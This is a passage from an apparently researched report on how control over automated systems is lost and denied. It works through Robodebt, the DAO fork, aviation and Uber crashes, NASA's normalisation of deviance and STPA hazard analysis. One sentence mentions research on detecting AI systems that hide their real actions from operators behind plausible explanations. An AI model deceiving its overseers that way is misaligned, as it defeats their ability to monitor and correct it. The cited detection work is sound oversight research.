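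This delay gave people time to act. An early plan to freeze the money failed when researchers found that it would leave the network open to attack. Developers then wrote a new version of Ethereum's software that would move the stolen ether, at an agreed point in the ledger, into a contract from which the investors could reclaim it. Nobody could impose this version, because the ledger is the record that the people running Ethereum's computers agree to keep. Most of them installed it, and the change took effect on 20 July, 33 days after the theft.

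A minority refused, arguing that people who will rewrite a ledger for a good reason may later rewrite it for a bad one, and that a promise of unchangeable contracts means little if a majority can break it. They kept the old ledger running, now called Ethereum Classic, on which the thief still had his coins. The rescue therefore led to a permanent split into two ledgers, each with its own currency.

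The users have been reluctant to accept those consequences again. In November 2017 somebody accidentally disabled a contract that many other accounts relied on, freezing more than 500,000 ether. It was then worth around $150 million, about three times the value of what the thief had taken from The DAO. A proposal to release the money lost an informal vote the following year, and the developers never adopted it.

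Tornado Cash would be a harder case than either. In 2016 the victims were members of the community, the thief was almost the only person who lost from the reversal, and the money did not move for weeks. With Tornado Cash, most of the victims are outsiders, many users of the pools have done nothing wrong, and stolen money can leave as soon as somebody enters the password. The pools are beyond the control of their developers and of any one government. The people who run Ethereum's computers could still agree to disable them, but there is little sign that they will, so the community as a whole is more accurately described as unwilling to stop the pools than unable to.

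### False debts in Australia

Robodebt was an Australian scheme that calculated debts automatically and that officials could have stopped on any working day. It began in 2015 as a budget measure to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits going back to 2010, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry. It ran until November 2019 and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme 'cruel and crude'*.

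The calculation compared two records. People on benefits reported their earnings every fortnight, and each payment depended on that fortnight's earnings. The tax office had only each person's total earnings for a longer period, often a whole year. If the two records seemed to disagree and the person did not supply payslips or other proof, which might be several years old, the program divided the annual income evenly across the year's 26 fortnights. It then recalculated each payment as if these averages were the true earnings.

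Suppose a student claims benefits for the first 13 fortnights of the tax year and correctly reports that she earned nothing. She then finds a job, stops claiming, and earns $1,000 in each of the other 13 fortnights, a total of $13,000. For simplicity, suppose the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above $100.

| | What happened while she claimed | What averaging assumed |
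|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight | $0 | $13,000 ÷ 26 = $500 |
| Reduction in each payment | $0 | 0.5 × ($500 − $100) = $200 |
| Debt over 13 fortnights | $0 | 13 × $200 = $2,600 |

She has told the truth and received the right amount, yet the program calculates that she owes $2,600. The method would have given the right answer for someone who earned $500 every fortnight of the year, but few people on benefits have such regular earnings. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher who analysed government data for the Royal Commission, points out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of 'income averaging' lacked basic common sense* that averaging was especially unsuitable for students, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

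This program's sums were simple enough for a schoolchild to repeat. Officials were also warned. The department responsible for social security policy received internal advice in 2014, before the scheme started, that averaging did not fit the law. Whiteford raised the problem in 2017, and in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts* he recalled thinking at the time that "they can't possibly have done that". APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary of the final report, dates heavy public criticism to the end of 2016, nearly three years before the government stopped using averaging as the only basis for a debt.

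The warnings failed partly because most of the people who gave them could correct only one debt at a time. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that a tribunal rejected income averaging in numerous cases. These decisions settled only the debts of the people who had appealed, and the program went on calculating everyone else's debts in the same way. The government did not challenge the decisions at a higher level, where a defeat would have been public and harder to confine to one person.

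The national ombudsman, which had a wider view of the scheme, investigated in 2017 but did not settle whether averaging was lawful. Holmes found that officials had misled the ombudsman's office about the 2014 advice, and *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces passages that criticise that office too. In 2018 an outside law firm drafted advice that averaging was unlawful, and the department left it as a draft. Each warning reached someone who either could not stop the whole scheme or chose not to.

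A recipient's lawsuit finally ended the scheme. After receiving advice that it would lose, the government announced in November 2019 that it would stop raising debts on averaging alone. Stopping was easy once the government had decided to do it, and the decision had taken nearly all of the time. If the scheme had raised debts at an even rate, about two-thirds of the total would have come after 2016. The true share may well be higher, because the scheme began with a pilot and expanded later.

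### Whether an unused power is lost control

One answer is that Robodebt was simply bad government. Effective control is an ability, and ministers and senior officials had it. They knew of the complaints and could have asked for a definite legal opinion, and the scheme stopped when they told their staff to stop it. On this view, saying that Robodebt ran out of control excuses the people who ran it. Albanese's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* quotes the Royal Commission's verdict that the scheme was "a costly failure of public administration".

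The other answer begins with the people outside those offices. A woman with a false debt could see the fault as soon as she opened the letter, but at best she could get her own debt cancelled. The public relied on tribunals, the ombudsman and government lawyers to notice such faults and get them corrected. These institutions were part of the outer control loop, and for four years that loop did not work. Chin and colleagues' heating system, set never to run at full power, is a fair comparison, because the people in the house stay cold even though the boiler could warm it.

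One partial test is Winner's question of whether a system behaves differently under different people. Three prime ministers and four ministers for human services held office while Robodebt was running, and none of them ended it before the lawsuit. This suggests that the pressures on these politicians mattered more than their character, but the evidence is weak because they all belonged to the same governing coalition and had reason to defend its policies.

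The two answers are compatible if each specifies whose control it describes. Ministers had effective control of Robodebt and failed to use it, while the people it billed and the public generally had no effective control. The ministers' failure matters for blame. The public's lack of control matters more when deciding whether a new system is safe because officials can switch it off, since that depends on how often officials with that power have actually used it.

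A government can also persist in an unlawful policy without computers, but automation contributed to Robodebt in two ways. Officials had used averaging before 2015, but staff looked at individual cases and could ask employers for the missing figures. The new system removed most of that work, and the department went from about 20,000 reviews a year to as many as 20,000 a week. It also removed many of the people who might have looked at a file, seen that the debt was absurd and refused to send the letter.

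### How dependence raises the cost of stopping

An operator who suspects a fault has to weigh the harm of letting the system run against the loss from stopping it unnecessarily. Let p be the probability that the fault is real, H the harm that stopping would prevent if it is, and C the loss from stopping. Stopping is worthwhile when p × H is greater than C, or equivalently when p is greater than C ÷ H.

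Suppose a company has just automated its payroll, and a serious fault would cost $1 million. The clerks who used to do the work are still there, so stopping the program for a day costs only $5,000. The manager should stop it if the chance of a serious fault is above 0.5%. Ten years later the clerks have left, other departments' programs take their figures directly from the payroll, and a day's stop costs $500,000. The manager should now wait until the chance is above 50%. She has the same authority and the same switch, but the chance of a fault that would justify using it is a hundred times higher. It also takes her longer to become that certain, and a real fault goes on doing harm in the meantime.

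This helps explain why some operators in the earlier cases found it easier to stop than others. Tyler Capital gave up only some profit when it left the market, whereas stopping Knight Capital's router would have interrupted its customers' orders. During the Morris worm outbreak, some administrators protected their machines by disconnecting them from the network, but then could not receive the messages that explained how to remove the worm. Still, a university in 1988 could go on teaching for a few days without the internet.

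The cost of stopping can also grow while a faulty system runs. The Australian government had counted on savings of more than a billion dollars from Robodebt, so ending it would have left a budget shortfall. Admitting that averaging was unlawful would also have meant repaying the debts already collected that way, and that bill grew every month the scheme ran. In 2020 the government promised to refund about A$720 million.

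An operator who depends on a system may still badly want to stop it, unlike the people Winner describes, who adapt their aims to their systems. In both cases, the switch may go unused, which makes it less reliable. Staff forget the manual procedure, or nobody writes one for the new equipment. Managers also cannot be sure what else will fail if they turn the system off, which gives them another reason to leave it on.

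When stopping a system would do great harm, "cannot stop" and "will not stop" are hard to tell apart. A hospital could switch off a faulty ventilator at any time, but if it has no spare and nobody to pump air by hand, the patient dies. With a spare beside the bed, the hospital can switch off the faulty one and keep the patient alive. An organisation can likewise limit the harm from stopping a system by paying for an alternative and practising with it. The payroll company might keep two clerks who can still do the work by hand, at perhaps $150,000 a year. In most years they would prevent nothing, and a rival without them would have lower costs.

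## Why loss of control is often denied

An organisation that has let its manual alternatives lapse can still truthfully say that it has an off switch. After an accident, the people responsible for a system may similarly say that the limits worked, that a supervisor was on duty, or that somebody could have stopped it. Some of these denials are correct, while others protect the speaker or are honest mistakes. Nobody seems to have counted how often people deny losing control, or how often those denials are wrong. The evidence that denial is common is anecdotal and comes mostly from famous accidents that scholars chose to illustrate the point.

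### A test for denials

A denial that control has been lost is convincing if the person making it can show that a named individual, or the holder of a named post, could have detected the failure and stopped it in time. This requires explaining what would have alerted that person, what they could have done and how long it would have taken. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, define a driver's ability in much the same way. They include competence and skill, but also the opportunity to perceive a problem, choose an action and carry it out.

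Tyler Capital would pass this test because its head of trading stopped the program before anything went wrong. The Australian government would also pass because its ministers had years in which to stop Robodebt. But anyone who claims that the whole market was under control on the afternoon of the Flash Crash has to say who was controlling it. Chilton wrote of the crash that "there was no one culprit", and he did not identify anyone who could have stopped the fall either.

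Knight Capital is a harder case. Anyone who read the early e-mails arguably had time to find the faulty server, but Knight had not designed those e-mails as alerts. Whether staff could have intervened must be judged by the information, training and tools they had that morning. Otherwise almost every accident would count as controllable, because in hindsight there is nearly always a warning that somebody might have noticed.

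An automatic safeguard can replace the named person if somebody chose a limit that covers this kind of fault and takes effect soon enough. Citigroup could fairly deny losing control of the orders its hard blocks stopped, but not of the shares it sold by mistake.

A denial that fails the test is unsupported, but it may still be true. People who claim that a system was out of control also have to prove their claim, by showing that those in a position to act lacked the information, the means or the time.

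### Authority in place of ability

People often fail the test by answering a question about effective control with a fact about formal control. US aviation rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for an aircraft and the final authority over its operation. Elish (2019) notes in *Moral Crumple Zones* that courts have consistently upheld this rule, even though the autopilot now controls the aircraft for far more of a flight than the pilot does. The rule reasonably assigns a duty, but it can't show that a pilot could have corrected a particular fault in the time available.

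The standards for autopilots have a similar effect. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails to save the aircraft, only the pilot is counted as having failed. Carmakers do something comparable when their terms of use require drivers of partly automated cars to stay alert and ready to take over at any moment.

CME Group was more careful when it said that its limits had "operated as designed" during the Flash Crash. This was true, but the limits were not designed to control the stock market, and a reader could mistake the statement for an assurance about the market as a whole.

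Legal liability gives firms a reason to deny losing control of their systems. The Market Access Rule requires American brokers to have effective controls over their orders, so a broker that says it could not stop its own router comes close to admitting a breach. Knight Capital's settlement contained no admission, which is consistent with this motive but does not show what its managers believed. Such motives are hard to document because firms rarely publish their lawyers' advice.

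The law can also give a firm a reason to say that an accident was beyond its control. In an American negligence case, the injured person generally has to show that the defendant took too little care and that the harm was foreseeable. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports training participants to apply these tests. The defendant gains by arguing that nobody could have foreseen the accident. The same firm might therefore tell a regulator that it had its system under control and tell a court that no reasonable person could have prevented what happened.

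### Blaming the nearest person

People who blame an operator imply that the operator was in control. Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, and the operator similarly absorbs blame that would otherwise damage the technology's reputation.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct reading of the water level. The operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Believing there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps that had started automatically. Within two weeks, a *Los Angeles Times* headline blamed the accident mainly on human error. A presidential commission wrote that it would have been a minor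 incident "except for human failures", although it also called for better control-room design. The operators had the authority and the means to keep the pumps running, but no reliable way to tell that they should.

Air France Flight 447 fits the idea less well. In 2009, ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. One pilot raised the nose until the aircraft stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. Pilots can recover from a stall by lowering the nose, and Elish accepts that the crew should have had the knowledge and time to do so.

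Their instruments then became misleading. When the nose was extremely high, the computer rejected the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. When a pilot lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning returned, as if the correct action had caused the problem. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board. American news reports focused on the pilots, but Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, though not yet on this aircraft. The people scheduling the replacements had much more time than the pilots to prevent the accident.

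In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the backup driver might face charges. Federal investigators then reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and that Uber's system had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking. In their final report in 2019, they found that the driver had been looking at her phone and that an attentive driver would probably have had time to react. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. At least two people could therefore have prevented the death: the driver, and whoever at Uber decided to run the car without its emergency braking.

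Experiments give Elish's idea some support. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), Awad, Levine and colleagues asked people about imaginary crashes in which a main driver and a backup driver both failed to avoid a pedestrian. Participants gave a machine main driver an average blame rating of 68 when its backup was another machine and 57 when its backup was human, although the main driver had done the same thing in both cases. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver about equally whether it was a person or a machine.

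Beckers and colleagues gave 250 people stories in which an automated car suddenly asks its driver to take over and then crashes. Participants recognised that distracted drivers were less able to step in, but did not blame them any less for it. On a 100-point scale, they rated the car's responsibility about 65 points below the driver's. They put about as much blame on drivers whose minds had merely wandered as on drivers who had chosen to read the news, for whom the blame may be reasonable because the choice itself was careless.

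Other experiments found different patterns of blame. *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) found that people blamed automated cars more than human drivers. *Who's to Blame* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) found that blame depended on who had violated a norm, regardless of whether the violator was human. The experimental support for the moral crumple zone is therefore strongest where a person and a machine share control and both fail. All these experiments measured how people judge short stories, so they are only indirect evidence of what companies or investigators say after real accidents.

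### How warnings come to look normal

Some people deny a loss of control because they sincerely believe that a known fault is under control. In *System Effects*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan traces how NASA came to believe this before it lost two space shuttles. She calls the process the normalisation of deviance, in which an organisation notices a system departing from its design, survives the departure, and gradually comes to treat it as expected.

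Under the space shuttle's design, hot gas was not supposed to erode the rubber seals in its booster rockets, and foam was not supposed to break off its fuel tank and hit the craft, but both happened. In both cases, engineers analysed the first incident, decided that the shuttle could tolerate the damage and let it fly again. Later incidents seemed to confirm that the shuttle was behaving as predicted. The eroded seals destroyed Challenger in 1986, and a foam strike destroyed Columbia in 2003.

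The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) shows how far shuttle managers had come to accept foam breaking off the fuel tank. Foam had come off one part of the tank on about 10% of the flights for which there was visible evidence. In October 2002 a large piece struck a booster. Managers had formally classed earlier losses from that part as flight anomalies, but they gave this one a lower status. Columbia launched three months later. After the accident, the shuttle programme's manager held up a piece of foam and discounted it as a probable cause, saying, "We were comfortable with it."

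Vaughan thinks the warnings were hard to read at the time. A flight with damage might be followed by several without any, so a repair seemed to have worked. Some warnings came from freak conditions, such as a severe cold spell in Florida, that seemed unlikely to recur. Others came so often that they became routine. Senior reviewers knew about the problems, which nobody had hidden, but relied on the project engineers' own assessment of the risk. NASA's safety staff depended on funding from the programmes they were supposed to check.

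Twenty-four successful launches before Challenger also reassured NASA, but a run that long would happen about 38% of the time even if each launch had a 4% chance of disaster.

Blame can help this process continue. Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules* quotes Vaughan's argument that the focus on managers and broken rules after Challenger "deflected attention" from the beliefs managers and engineers had developed together. NASA moved the managers responsible to other posts or let them retire early, and 17 years later it lost Columbia in a similar way.

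The Columbia report does not independently confirm Vaughan's theory, because she worked on the board's staff and, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, largely wrote the relevant chapter. The theory also rests heavily on two disasters at one agency. NASA did not treat every anomaly as normal, since it grounded the shuttle, sometimes for months, over other faults that looked more dangerous. Testing how well normalisation predicts accidents would also require studying organisations that lived with similar anomalies without harm.

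Trading firms show some of the same signs. Citigroup did not act on alerts, and Knight made only a narrow fix after its 2011 loss. Neither case proves that staff had come to see danger as normal, since an overworked team might have done the same.

### Whether people overestimate their own control

Psychologists have proposed a more general reason for sincere denials: people tend to believe they control events that depend on chance. In 1975 Ellen Langer reported an experiment on this effect, which she called the illusion of control. About fifty office workers bought lottery tickets for a dollar each. Some chose their ticket and others received one at random. Every ticket had the same chance of winning, but when the experimenter later offered to buy the tickets back, those who had chosen wanted $8.67 on average and the others $1.96, according to *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition*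 (Monson, James and colleagues, 2024).

Later researchers have struggled to reproduce the illusion of control. *The illusion of the illusion of control* (2015), a post on a statistics blog, quotes a 1995 article that reports four failed attempts. *Click'n'Roll* reports no illusion in a test with real incentives, either when people controlled how the uncertainty was resolved or when they controlled which lottery they played.

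The largest challenge came from *Does Choice Cause an Illusion* (Klusowski, Small and Simmons, 2021), which reported 17 experiments with 10,825 people. In one, participants could bet up to 50 cents on a number. When all the numbers had the same chance of winning, people bet 18 cents on average whether or not they had chosen their number. When some numbers had a better chance, people who could choose bet 25 cents on average and those who couldn't bet 20, so the method could detect the effect of a real advantage.

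In some of the experiments, people who chose one of several identical boxes rated their own box as slightly more likely to contain a prize. Klusowski and colleagues traced this to a minority who already thought some boxes were luckier. Someone who believes the middle box is lucky will take it if she can choose, and feel confident. If the experimenter assigns her a box at random, she will probably get a different one and feel less confident, even though her beliefs about the boxes are the same.

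They offered other explanations for Langer's result. Her tickets featured football players, so people may have wanted to keep a favourite player, or expected to regret selling their chosen ticket if it won.

Monson and colleagues repeated the last of these experiments with 3,064 people and three boxes. Of those who had chosen a box, 22.0% wrongly gave the boxes unequal chances, compared with 22.2% of those who had received one at random and 20.7% of those who answered beforehand. Choice alone therefore probably does not create an illusion of control. These experiments do not rule out other causes that Langer proposed, such as competition and active involvement.

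A study of professional traders comes closer to automated markets. In *Trading on illusions*, Fenton-O'Creevy, Nicholson and colleagues (2003) tested 107 people in four organisations. Alpha Architect (2014) describes them as 52 traders, 40 managers of traders and 15 senior managers at investment banks in London. While watching a moving chart, they pressed keys that had no effect on it, then rated how much they had influenced it. According to a column reposted by Daily Speculations, some participants realised the keys did nothing, while others were convinced they had full control. Those who claimed more influence tended to earn less and get lower performance ratings from their managers.

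This is a correlation, so it does not show that the illusion made anyone a worse trader. Also, because the true answer in the task was zero, people could not guess too low, and every mistake looked like overconfidence. A fairer test would include a version in which the keys worked, to see whether the same people then underestimated their influence. Misjudging a chart for a minute also differs from misjudging a trading program that one supervises every day. The study makes it plausible that some supervisors overestimate their control, but it cannot explain why a firm would deny losing control after an accident.

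### The algorithm as an excuse

Claiming that nobody was in control can be just as convenient. A firm that says "the algorithm did it" presents the result of its own choices as something that happened to it. In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum listed blaming the computer as one of four barriers to accountability. In systems without AI, this excuse hides the fact that people chose every rule. Robodebt's program, for instance, did the calculation that officials had asked for.

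The excuse can be partly true. Knight's staff could not stop their router in time, but the firm was no less responsible for it.

The Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. When a technician quickly entered a particular series of wrong commands, the machine could deliver radiation while indicating that it had not. The technician could not know this unless the patient complained of pain. A *New York Times* headline attributed the error to a "Computer Mistake". This rightly cleared the technicians, but programmers and executives had made the decisions that put the faulty software into hospitals. Elish presents the case as an exception to her own theory because the blame had already fallen on the manufacturer by the time the accidents became widely known.

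Blaming a machine can hurt the victim. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in stories about harm involving generative AI, and to divide the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the system and the system itself. Of the jurors, 36% gave the system some of the fault. The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again without it.

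Suppose a juror first assigns 30% of the blame to the system, 50% to the company and 20% to the user, then revises this to 60% for the company and 40% for the user. Two-thirds of the system's share has moved to the user, although the company chose to deploy the system. Depending on the measure used, some of the blame shifted to the victim or the user in 27% to 73% of the cases where jurors had blamed the system.

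Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* describes an experiment in which the researcher sometimes gave an AI system a name, an age, a height and a hobby. Participants tended to blame the AI more when they thought it had a more human-like mind, and when they had to divide the blame, they blamed the company less. A program that sells shares in proportion to volume has no such human traits, so blaming the system may work less well as an excuse when it doesn't use AI.

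Stories of runaway machines also attract attention, so journalists and authors have a reason to tell them, though the evidence for this is anecdotal too. One early headline about the Arizona crash said that a self-driving Uber had killed a pedestrian "Where Robots Roam". Coverage began to focus on the backup driver after the police released video of her looking down. Stories with a human villain can attract just as much attention, as the interest in Sarao's prosecution showed.

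### What a denial is evidence of

A firm's statements cannot support a critic's theory that it lost control if no statement by the firm could count against that theory. This happens when the critic takes an admission as confirmation and a denial as a sign that the firm has something to hide. Critics may be tempted to reason this way because firms have so many motives for denial.

When a firm denies losing control, that is weak evidence that it kept it, because most firms would say the same thing either way. Suppose 100 firms have had accidents, and 50 of them lost control. All 50 firms that kept control deny losing it, and so do 40 of the 50 that lost it. Of these 90 denials, 40 are false, so a denial lowers the chance that a firm lost control only from 50% to 44%.

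A denial is evidence that a firm has lost control only if firms that have lost control are more likely to issue one than firms that have not. This could be the case if firms with nothing to explain usually stay silent, but then a critic would also have to accept silence as evidence that a firm has kept control.

Winner's idea of reverse adaptation can be misused in the same way. If a critic says that everyone who feels in control has just adapted to the machine, no satisfied user can count as a counterexample. Winner's example of the schools avoids this problem because anyone can check whether pupils write worse than they used to.

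Investigators can test whether a denial conceals a loss of control if they have something to compare it with. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) propose comparing what AI systems tell their operators with what the systems' actions reveal, to find any that hide what they are really doing behind plausible explanations. Investigators can do the same with a trading firm by comparing its account of an accident with its order records and the times of its alerts. If the records show that a supervisor saw the fault and could have stopped it before the losses mounted, the firm's denial was correct, even if the firm stood to gain from it.

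## How to recognise missing control before a failure

Before an accident, anyone can check whether somebody could detect a fault and stop the system in time. They can ask who that person is today and what that person would do. Investigators can compare a firm's denial with its records only after an accident.

### Questions to ask in advance

An owner, a regulator or a customer can ask these questions about any automated system, including one that has never failed.

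| Question | Evidence to ask for | A worrying answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who would notice a fault? | A named person or post for every hour the system runs | "The team would." |
| From what signal? | An alert designed for this purpose, showing the limit as well as the reading | "It would show up in the figures." |
| Who may stop the system? | Written authority to stop it without asking anyone, and guidance on when to do so | "That would be a management decision." |
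| How long would stopping take? | Times from a drill, compared with how fast the harm would grow | "We can switch it off instantly." |
| What would stopping cost, and who would pay? | An estimate, and a manual alternative that still works | "We can't stop it during working hours." |
| Has anyone rehearsed it? | The date and result of the last drill under a realistic load | "The switch worked when we installed it." |
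| What if many copies or rivals act at once? | A test in which other programs respond to the same event | "Each program passed its tests." |

A firm can check whether it could stop a failure in time by comparing how long its staff need with how long they have. If a faulty order router would lose $2 million a minute and the firm could bear a loss of $10 million, staff have five minutes to stop it. Suppose that in a drill they take one minute to notice the fault, four to diagnose it, two to decide and one to disconnect the router. The firm would lose $16 million in those eight minutes, so it lacks effective control over this harm even though nothing has gone wrong yet. If staff disconnected the router first and diagnosed the fault later, they would need four minutes and the loss would be $8 million.

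Managers can give reassuring answers in good faith because they have checked the wrong thing. The SEC found that Knight Capital's staff disagreed about whether some of the firm's written procedures required them to evaluate its controls or only to confirm that controls existed. Confirming that controls exist cannot reveal a control that nobody thought of. The firm's description of its own systems also left out one trading desk until July 2012, a few weeks before the accident, although that desk had made erroneous trades in the previous months.

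Shen also asks what happens when a customer has a good reason to place an order above the limit. If the firm has no agreed procedure, staff must either refuse the order or improvise a workaround, which they may later use for a mistaken order.

Shen also explains why passing tests is weak evidence. Programmers usually test each piece of code separately, then repeat the tests after every change. But a trading program makes a long series of choices, and faults tend to occur in sequences that no test has covered. Twenty yes-or-no choices allow more than a million sequences. Firms therefore need to simulate the whole system, including rare events such as an exchange halting trading halfway through a sale. They cannot simulate everything, so they also need a way to decide which sequences matter.

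### Working back from the harm

Older safety analysis methods concentrate on parts that break. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts list a system's components, ask how each could fail and score the consequences. In fault tree analysis, they start with an accident and work back through the combinations of failures that could cause it. The German car industry's association notes that companies still typically analyse software risks with methods designed mainly for hardware (VDA, 2025).

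These methods can miss accidents in which nothing breaks. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a day when car ferries in Washington state came to a standstill because rental cars would not start on arrival. The rental company had fitted an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with its engine off. The ferry's movement triggered the devices, which worked as designed.

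System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts work through four steps, illustrated here with a router like Knight's, which splits customers' orders into smaller ones and never compares the orders it has sent with those it has received.

The analysts first list the losses that the people affected cannot accept. For the router, these could be the firm going bankrupt or other investors trading at badly distorted prices. The analysts then describe the hazards, which are states of the system that would lead to such a loss under the worst conditions. One hazard is that the firm buys more shares than its customers asked for, so the corresponding safety constraint is that it must never do this.

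**Control structure.** Next, the analysts draw the system as a set of control loops. Supervisors instruct the router, the router sends orders to exchanges, and the exchanges report completed trades. For each controller, the analysts list its responsibilities, the information it needs to meet them, and the source of that information. The router must stop when an order is complete, so it needs to track how many shares remain to be bought, which requires a count of the completed trades. If the diagram has no arrow taking that count to the router, the analysts have already found a gap.

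**Unsafe control actions.** The analysts then take each action and consider four ways in which it could cause a hazard.

| How the action could be unsafe | Router sends an order | Supervisor disconnects the router |
|---|---|---|
| It does not happen when needed | A customer's protective sale never takes place | A faulty router goes on trading |
| It happens when it does harm | The router buys more after the customer has all the shares | A healthy router stops with a trade half finished |
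| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The order arrives after the price has moved | The loss has already passed what the firm can bear |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | Does not apply, because an order is a single message | The router goes back to work before anyone has removed the fault |

Leveson and Thomas tell analysts not to leave out an entry just because a safeguard already exists, since the safeguard may fail when needed or may not cover the fault. Knight's checks on incoming orders, for example, did not cover the fault that occurred there.

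**Causal scenarios.** Finally, the analysts ask why each unsafe action might happen. The router might buy too many shares because its hardware fails or because another system sends it a wrong instruction. Its rules might have been faulty from the start, or a later change might have made them inadequate. It might also lack accurate information because the count of completed trades is wrong, late or missing. They also consider correct commands that have no effect, such as when a supervisor presses "disconnect" but the router keeps sending orders.

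A separate program could address several of these causes. It would add up the orders leaving the router, compare them with the orders that entered it, and cut off the router if the total is too high. The analysts can identify this remedy once they know that the router could send too many orders and that nothing would stop it, even if they don't foresee that a technician will one day forget a server.

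This example benefits from hindsight, since a gap is easy to find once it has caused a failure. The analysts could also have missed it by drawing the router as a connection between customers and exchanges that makes no decisions. A fairer test would give analysts a system that had an accident they do not know about. Leveson and Thomas report that in some comparisons of this kind only STPA found the cause, but they developed and teach the method, and they give no figures.

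### How well STPA performs

Leveson and Thomas also claim that in every evaluation, STPA found all the scenarios that the older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. Other researchers' results are more mixed.

In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) trained 21 students in three methods. Groups of seven students then analysed a train door, a car's anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-warning system, using a different method for each system.

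| Method | Average share of the safety requirements reported | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree analysis | 23% | 88 minutes |

STPA took about 23% longer than FMEA but produced about 36% more requirements, so the extra time was worthwhile. However, the shares add up to 100%, so they only measure the methods against one another, not the proportion of real dangers that each found. Each average also comes from only three group sessions of students with little experience of safety analysis.

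*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) applied both methods to a system that brakes a car automatically before a collision. STPA found 22 hazards, half of which FMEA missed. FMEA found 21, including eight that STPA missed, most of which involved the failure of a component. This contradicts the claim that STPA always finds everything the older methods find. STPA gave more detailed causes, especially for late or missing messages between components. Since a different person applied each method, some of the differences may be due to the analysts.

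The same doubt applies to *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks* (McCormack, Read and Hulme), which compared STPA with three other methods that look at whole systems. STPA agreed best with a benchmark analysis, but only one analyst used each method. *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, 2022) checked whether people who repeat an analysis get the same result. STPA identified the most risks of the three methods tested, but its consistency and accuracy were only weak to moderate, and the differences between the methods were not statistically significant. A firm should therefore not treat one analyst's STPA report as a complete list of its dangers.

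Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* that no method can guarantee such a list. Leveson and Thomas describe their four kinds of unsafe action as provably complete, meaning that every unsafe action belongs to one of the four, but an analyst may still miss particular actions or circumstances.

STPA can also produce more results than anyone can use. If a system has 10 controllers with five actions each, analysts must consider 200 entries, and six possible causes for each entry make 1,200 scenarios. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) warns that the number of items can grow exponentially. *A Scalable Framework for the Management of STPA Requirements* (2025) says that engineers lack an established way to rank the resulting requirements, a particular problem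 when a design changes quickly.

If a firm finds the method too slow for a competitive business, its analysts can concentrate on the one loss that matters most, according to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025). A trading firm, for example, could consider only the scenarios that might bankrupt it. It would still have to draw the full control structure, and it would learn less about harm to other investors. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a more formal way of writing the causal scenarios, partly to help beginners who get stuck and partly to make gaps easier to see.

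Markets are harder to analyse than routers because no single organisation designs them. An analyst who drew the control structure of the stock market before the Flash Crash would have found many firms and exchanges, but nobody above them who could act within minutes. Finding that gap is useful and requires no forecast, but the diagram does not show how strongly the programs will amplify one another's trades on a particular afternoon. In the toy model of that crash, the outcome depended on how often traders resold each contract, which an analyst could learn only by measuring the running market.

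### Checking whether old assumptions still hold

Some warnings from a running system need no statistics. Every safeguard rests on assumptions, and people can check whether these are still true.

Leveson and Thomas give the example of the 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen, Germany. Both aircraft carried a device that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Its designers knew that a ground controller might give the opposite instruction, so they relied on pilots to follow the device. They also assumed that airlines would train pilots to do this and that two controllers would be on duty. But the control centre had been without its second controller at night for some time, and for a long time the airline had not trained its pilots to follow the device. Anyone who checked could have discovered both facts before the collision, but apparently nobody had the job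 of checking.

They recommend writing down each important assumption, how and when somebody will check it, and what to do if it turns out to be false. Some checks can wait until a particular event, which they call a signpost. At Knight, the decision to reuse an old marker on orders would have been an obvious signpost, since the firm was assuming that nothing would ever start the code tied to that marker. Citigroup could have treated the end of the pandemic's market turmoil as a signpost for reviewing the limit it had loosened.

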